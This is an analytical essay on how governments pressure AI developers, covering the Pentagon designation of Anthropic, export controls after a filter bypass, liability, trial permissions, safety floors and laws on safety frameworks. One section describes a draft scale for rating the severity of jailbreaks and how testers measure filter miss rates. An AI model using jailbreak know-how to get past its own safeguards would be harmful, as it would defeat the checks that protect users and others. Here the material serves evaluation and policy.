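Suppose a developer thinks a limit on military use is worth $300 million to it in trust among staff and other customers. It will keep the limit if that means losing a $200 million contract. If the government can also drive away contractors who would have spent another $400 million, keeping the limit costs $600 million and the developer will probably drop it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to this power in her dissent. She wrote that Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading lets the defence secretary force a supplier to either accept his terms or be labelled a security threat.

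The former officials told the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might bring a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The majority's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The judges also stressed that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, which may give developers that want to sell to the Pentagon a reason to put limits only in their contracts, where they are easier to ignore than limits trained into the model.

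| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Regulator | Customer |
| What it wanted | A filter that blocked more | No limits on lawful uses |
| Penalty | Loss of both models' users worldwide | Exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it |
| Anthropic's response | Blocked more and promised early access | Kept both limits and sued |
| Outcome | Controls lifted after 18 days | Still in court after more than eight months |

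Anthropic gave way where resistance would have harmed it most. Satisfying the Commerce Department meant annoying some programmers, but every further week of shutdown damaged its main business. Giving in to the Pentagon would have meant abandoning limits it had defended in public to save a small share of its revenue. The designation did not spoil its share sale in November, so a large company can survive this kind of penalty. A smaller company that depended on defence work might not have risked it.

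### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an order meant to make the government's role more predictable. It directed officials to design a voluntary system by 1 August under which developers could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order stated that it was not intended to create a compulsory licence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

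Early access could have helped with Fable 5. The government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them, so a 30-day preview might have given Anthropic and the officials enough time to find and close the same bypass before anyone depended on the model. But if Anthropic had started the preview only when the model was otherwise ready, it would have delayed the launch for longer than the suspension lasted. Developers can avoid much of that delay by sharing a nearly finished model.

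The system was less voluntary in practice than on paper. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. When the test went badly, the government used export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". An official then said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Developers that summer had to seek approval without knowing the standard for getting it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went through government reviews, which the company said were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

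### A common scale for bypasses

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft from Anthropic covers only hacking. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
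|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Ease of discovery | A trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is already public |

A bypass with no capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding belongs there if Anthropic's tests were right, but it would score high on the first two criteria if the account in Fox Business was right. With the scale, both sides would have known to check whether other models can do the same thing, which they could test in a day or two, though the scale would not have settled the disagreement.

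Measuring the gain from a bypass against other available tools means that the same bypass scores lower as rivals release stronger or less guarded models, even if attackers find it just as useful. Several developers could each judge bypasses of their own safeguards harmless because the others' models offered the same help. OpenAI's competitor clause raises a similar problem.

The draft also lets people raise a rating above the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but never lower it. This is sensible for safety, since nobody can anticipate every kind of attack, but it means a developer with a low score could not be sure of avoiding a shutdown. The scale also doesn't address demands like the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon objected to a safeguard that worked.

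### How far the two cases generalise

Both disputes involved the same company and administration, which had quarrelled before. Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, according to Tom's Hardware, but Hegseth celebrated them as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the developer had been on better terms with officials, they might have contacted it and given it a short time to fix the filter.

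OpenAI also had to limit a launch at the government's request that summer, so personal hostility can't explain everything. American developers in general therefore seem to face pressure to show officials a powerful model before release. There is much less reason to expect shutdowns within hours or supply-chain bans to be common. Other governments have worked more slowly, as Ofcom did with X over Grok's images.

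A regulator that can close a product overnight without having to publish its reasons gives developers an incentive to block too much. Developers may also drop a safeguard if a customer can do more to punish them than take its business elsewhere. How strongly other developers respond to these pressures is unknown. The military contracts that Anthropic's rivals signed after March would be useful evidence, especially if those rivals first asked for limits of their own and then accepted "all lawful uses".

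## Which rules would change a developer's incentives?

A rule announced in advance lets a developer predict the consequences of a weak safeguard, whereas an emergency order punishes one failure without making clear how to avoid the next. Lawmakers and economists have mainly considered four such rules: liability for harm, required permission before a wider release, a minimum level of safety, and holding developers to their own published plans.

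### Making someone pay for the harm

The best argument for liability is that officials don't need to know which safeguards work. The developer knows its model better than they do, and large enough damages give it a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Liability set at the right level can lead a developer to make the choices that are best for society.

But a company can't pay more than it owns. In an invented example, a company worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would remove the danger.

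| What the company takes into account | Its expected loss |
|---|---|
| All of the damage | $500 million |
| Only what it could pay | $50 million |
| Victims can prove the cause in one case in five | $10 million |
| They are paid ten years later, and the company values money 10% less for each year of delay | $3.5 million |

Society would want the safeguard, but the company would save money by skipping it. Courts could make up for the untraced cases by charging five times the damage in the cases victims prove. That works for small harms, but here the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for even the original damage. Compulsory insurance would help more, because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance. But the insurer would first have to estimate that risk, and might refuse to cover damage on this scale.

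Liability may have too little effect even on a company with unlimited money. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products will do. A developer that doesn't expect to pay damages won't spend much to avoid them.

### Should the developer or the operator pay?

Many harms involve both a developer and someone who relied on its product. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies professionals, such as doctors, who act on an AI system's advice. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident answer with no sound basis. The doctor can check the advice, which takes effort, and the developer can invest in accuracy, but the doctor can't see how much the developer has invested.

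If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks the AI's output whenever checking is worthwhile. The developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for mistakes and can't charge more for improvements that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor may stop checking.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that fit a surgeon deciding whether to operate. The operation is worth 4 to the surgeon. In 30% of cases, it would cause 20 of harm to the patient and 4 of reputational harm to the surgeon. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table shows the results for two starting levels of accuracy.

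| Advice correct at first | Who is liable | Does the surgeon check? | Advice correct after investment | Patients harmed per 1,000 cases | Net value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Surgeon | Yes | 75% | 15 | 1.12 |
| 75% | Developer | No | 82% | 55 | 0.99 |
| 90% | Surgeon | Yes | 90% | 6 | 2.04 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 95% | 16 | 2.19 |

The best liability rule may change as AI improves. Making the surgeon liable is better than making the developer liable while the system is unreliable, but this reverses once the system's advice starts out correct more than about 83% of the time. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better only if it leads operators to check the system's advice.

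In the last row, developer liability has the higher net value even though it harms more patients, because about 66 operations per 100 cases go well instead of 57 and nobody spends time on checks. The row deserves some caution, since a patient might weigh these harms and benefits differently.

One compromise is to make the developer liable only if the doctor has checked. This keeps doctors alert, but some would check just to shift liability to the developer. Courts would also need proof of what each doctor did.

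If customers can see how accurate the system is, however, the developer can charge more for a better product, and operator liability gives both the developer and the operator the right incentives. Published test results could therefore partly replace a liability rule.

The model fits misuse less well. A tutoring company can check its chatbot's algebra, but it can hardly check whether the underlying AI model would help a stranger make a weapon. Since operator liability is worthwhile only when it leads to useful checks, the same reasoning favours making the developer liable for misuse, subject to the limits on what the developer can pay.

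European law has partly adopted this approach. De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The EU withdrew a broader proposal that would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for many kinds of damage.

### Permission in two stages

A regulator can also control how many people receive a product. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator either approve a full release or limit the developer to a trial of a certain size. After a trial, the regulator would either allow the product to spread or order its withdrawal.

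Economists would usually try a tax first. If each user of a product causes 15 of expected harm to other people, a tax of 15 per user should make the developer take that harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax fails when developers disagree with the regulator about the risk and the regulator can't tell what the developers believe.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. A product is worth 10 to each of a million people in each of two periods. It is either harmless or does 20 of harm to others for every user. The regulator thinks there is a 75% chance that it is harmful, so the expected harm is 15 per user, which exceeds the benefit. A trial in the first period has a 10% chance of revealing whether the product is harmful if 1% of people receive it, and a 50% chance if 25% do.

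On the regulator's view of the risk, the best trial has 62,500 users. An optimistic developer, which sees only a 10% chance of harm, would often choose a far larger one:

| Rule for the first period | Users chosen by the optimist | Users chosen by a developer that agrees with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for actual harm afterwards | 1,000,000 | 62,500 |
| Tax of 15 per user | 810,000 | 62,500 |
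| Tax of 28 per user | 62,500 | About 4,800 |
| No more than 62,500 users | 62,500 | 62,500 |

The optimistic developer runs too large a trial even when it pays the tax of 15, because it is confident that the results will be good and that it will profit from them later. A tax of 28 corrects this but nearly stops the more cautious developer from learning anything. The regulator can't solve the problem by asking developers what they believe, since every optimist would claim to be cautious to pay the lower tax.

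A limit on the number of users works for both. It also works if the developer couldn't afford to pay for the harm, because it doesn't rely on payment. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could do the same if it took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit, but such a tax is effectively a limit.

The main weakness is that the outcome depends on the regulator's judgement. In the example, a trial of 62,500 people has only a 25% chance of settling the question, and if it doesn't, the regulator blocks the product. So if the optimist is right about the risk, the public would probably lose a harmless and useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that dominant companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, and that governments would need a lot of computing power and expertise to run such a system.

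### Financial sandboxes and self-driving cars

Regulators in two industries already do something similar. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try new financial products on a limited group of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Authorities in the United States and Germany have run pilot programmes that confine self-driving cars to certain areas and conditions.

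AI trials are harder to contain than trials of financial services or self-driving cars. A financial regulator knows which customers took part in a trial and can ask what happened to them. A self-driving car can injure a passer-by, but only within the pilot area, and people usually notice a crash. But someone in an AI trial of 62,500 people can send fraudulent emails to millions of others, so limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of victims in the same way.

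Small trials also miss rare harms. If one user in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, there is about a 54% chance that a trial of 62,500 users includes no such person. If the trial does include one, that person may do enough damage to make the trial a disaster.

Two-stage permission suits a new companion feature better than a model that might help build weapons, because the feature's risks fall mostly on users whom researchers can follow for months. It can't work for models with published weights, which the developer couldn't withdraw if ordered to.

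The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 resembled the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. Under that policy, the decision to go further depends on the trial's results, but the GPT-5.6 launch had no known standard for making that decision.

### When a minimum standard makes a product less safe

Under a minimum standard, or floor, the regulator requires a certain level of safety and penalises anyone who falls short, without having to trace harm or guess what developers believe. But an AI product often has two makers, and a floor that binds only one of them can lead the other to do less about safety.

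*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and an operator that adapts it for a setting such as a hospital. The developer builds in some level of safety, and the operator can then add more. They share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, which the two split equally, and each party's cost is the square of what it contributes. The table applies a floor to the operator's finished product:

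| Floor | Developer's contribution | Operator's contribution | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a floor of 0.4, the developer knows that the operator must reach 0.4 to sell the product. If the developer contributes nothing, it still receives half the revenue from that safety, or 0.20, at no cost. If it contributes 0.25 as before, it receives 0.25 but pays 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. So it stops contributing, and the operator does only what the law requires. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no floor.

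Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on operators will backfire when costs follow this kind of curve, both parties would invest in safety and performance without regulation, and work on either one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. Only floors at or below the level that the market would have reached anyway can backfire. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

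Minimum safety requirements for both parties can make both better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, total safety doubles and each party's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, neither party could trust the other to do its share.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model where operators compete and bargain over fees. In that model, a floor on operators either changes nothing or raises total safety, though a very strict one may lead them to give up using AI. The difference probably comes from how the developer gets paid. A developer that receives a fixed share of revenue profits from safety work that the law forces on the operator. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee, so it can recover part of what its own safety work saves its customers. Both analyses are theoretical, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement,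 so neither shows how often real floors backfire.

California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, is an example of a standard for operators. It covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must check ages or treat every user as a child. By default, children may use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

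A company such as Character.AI can't leave these time limits to whoever trained the model, and a developer that runs its own chatbot has no other company to rely on. The danger that Laufer and colleagues describe is greater for the law's requirement to reduce risks such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, because both the model's training and the operator's filters affect those risks.

### Three laws on safety plans

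California, New York and the European Union have each turned part of what developers used to promise voluntarily into a legal duty.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Publish and implement a safety framework, and register with the state | Assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models |
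| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission's AI Office |

The two American laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The company must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial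 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that large developers must give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

New York shortens the usual reporting time to 72 hours (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). When the governor first signed the law in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue over missing reports and false statements (EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The office didn't mention suing a company that broke its own framework and admitted it. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*).

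The American fines are small for the companies involved. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every two hours in 2025. The European penalty is a more serious threat, because three per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year would have been about $138 million.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, even before release, and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a fine (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

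The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

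The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own reporting and audit duties. One of its sponsors now plans to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, argues that differing state rules are hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That concern applies less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their heaviest duties apply only to large companies.

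### Will companies promise less?

A company that must keep its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a company considers promising eight weeks of outside testing before every launch. The promise would earn it trust worth $20 million. But there is a 10% chance that a rival will launch first, and waiting would then cost the company $500 million.

If the fine were $1 million, the company would make the promise and break it if the rival launched. If the fine were $300 million, the company would not make the promise. It would still break one if the rival launched, because paying the fine would be cheaper than waiting, and the expected fine of $30 million would be more than the promise is worth. If the fine were above $500 million, the company would keep its promise, but it would make one only if the trust it gained were worth more than $50 million. It might be, since customers have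 more reason to believe a promise that is so expensive to break.

A law can avoid this problem by specifying what the promise must contain. SB 53 does this only in part, because it requires a framework to cover subjects such as danger thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but largely lets the company choose how strict to be. The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to address the risks those models pose.

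OpenAI offers an early test because it now has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. The older Preparedness Framework still covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

| | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
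| Release | Not if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Not until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Halt in development at the most dangerous level | No explicit promise | Promised until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| Lower requirements if a rival is careless | No such clause | Allowed under four conditions |

The legal document commits OpenAI to more in some respects, because it covers much smaller disasters and has no competitor clause. But only the voluntary document includes a promise to halt development, which could burden OpenAI more than any other promise. The legal document also sorts models into three tiers of danger without stating which safeguards each tier requires.

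We would expect this pattern if OpenAI were avoiding legally binding promises that might prove expensive. OpenAI gives an innocent explanation, which is that the laws use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and it wants to be able to develop its voluntary framework separately. Voluntary promises also carry legal risk, since several states are already suing OpenAI over its safety claims.

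Changes over time would be better evidence. The law would be raising OpenAI's commitments if the company moved successful voluntary practices into the legal document, but it would have become a ceiling if the company cut its voluntary framework back to the legal minimum. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the legal document within 30 days, with reasons, so outsiders should be able to track at least that document.

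### What someone would have to measure

All of these rules work better if someone outside the company can tell how well a safeguard performs. For a filter, the most important figure is the share of dangerous requests it misses. If a filter blocks all of 300 typical dangerous requests, including disguised ones, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. The tester would need about 3,000 requests, all blocked, to be as confident that it misses fewer than 0.1%.

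The tester should replace the requests regularly so that a developer can't train its filter to pass, and should measure false positives as well.

When a developer and an operator both contribute to a product, the tester should examine the developer's model separately from the finished product. Otherwise the product could pass without the regulator noticing that the developer had stopped contributing. In a two-stage trial, the regulator also needs to know which harms the developer looked for and how long it followed users.

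Outsiders also need to know when a safeguard changes. California's 30-day rule covers changes to a framework, and the state requires a new report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model. A company could probably change a filter's threshold without triggering either requirement. Anthropic announced its looser biology filter in August 2026, but another company might not have.

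A useful notice would include the date, whether the safeguard now permits more or less, and the miss rates before and after, which Anthropic left out. If some details would help attackers, the developer could give them only to the regulator.

Governments are starting to build the capacity to check such figures. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will require independent audits under a law that takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). California left audits out of SB 53 after the governor vetoed an earlier bill that included them, but the law's author expects them to return (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). In November 2026 the state recommended new safety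 standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Audits alone would not be enough, because a developer can loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. The EU's anonymous reporting tool for insiders could help, since the engineer who changes the filter's threshold knows about it the same day.
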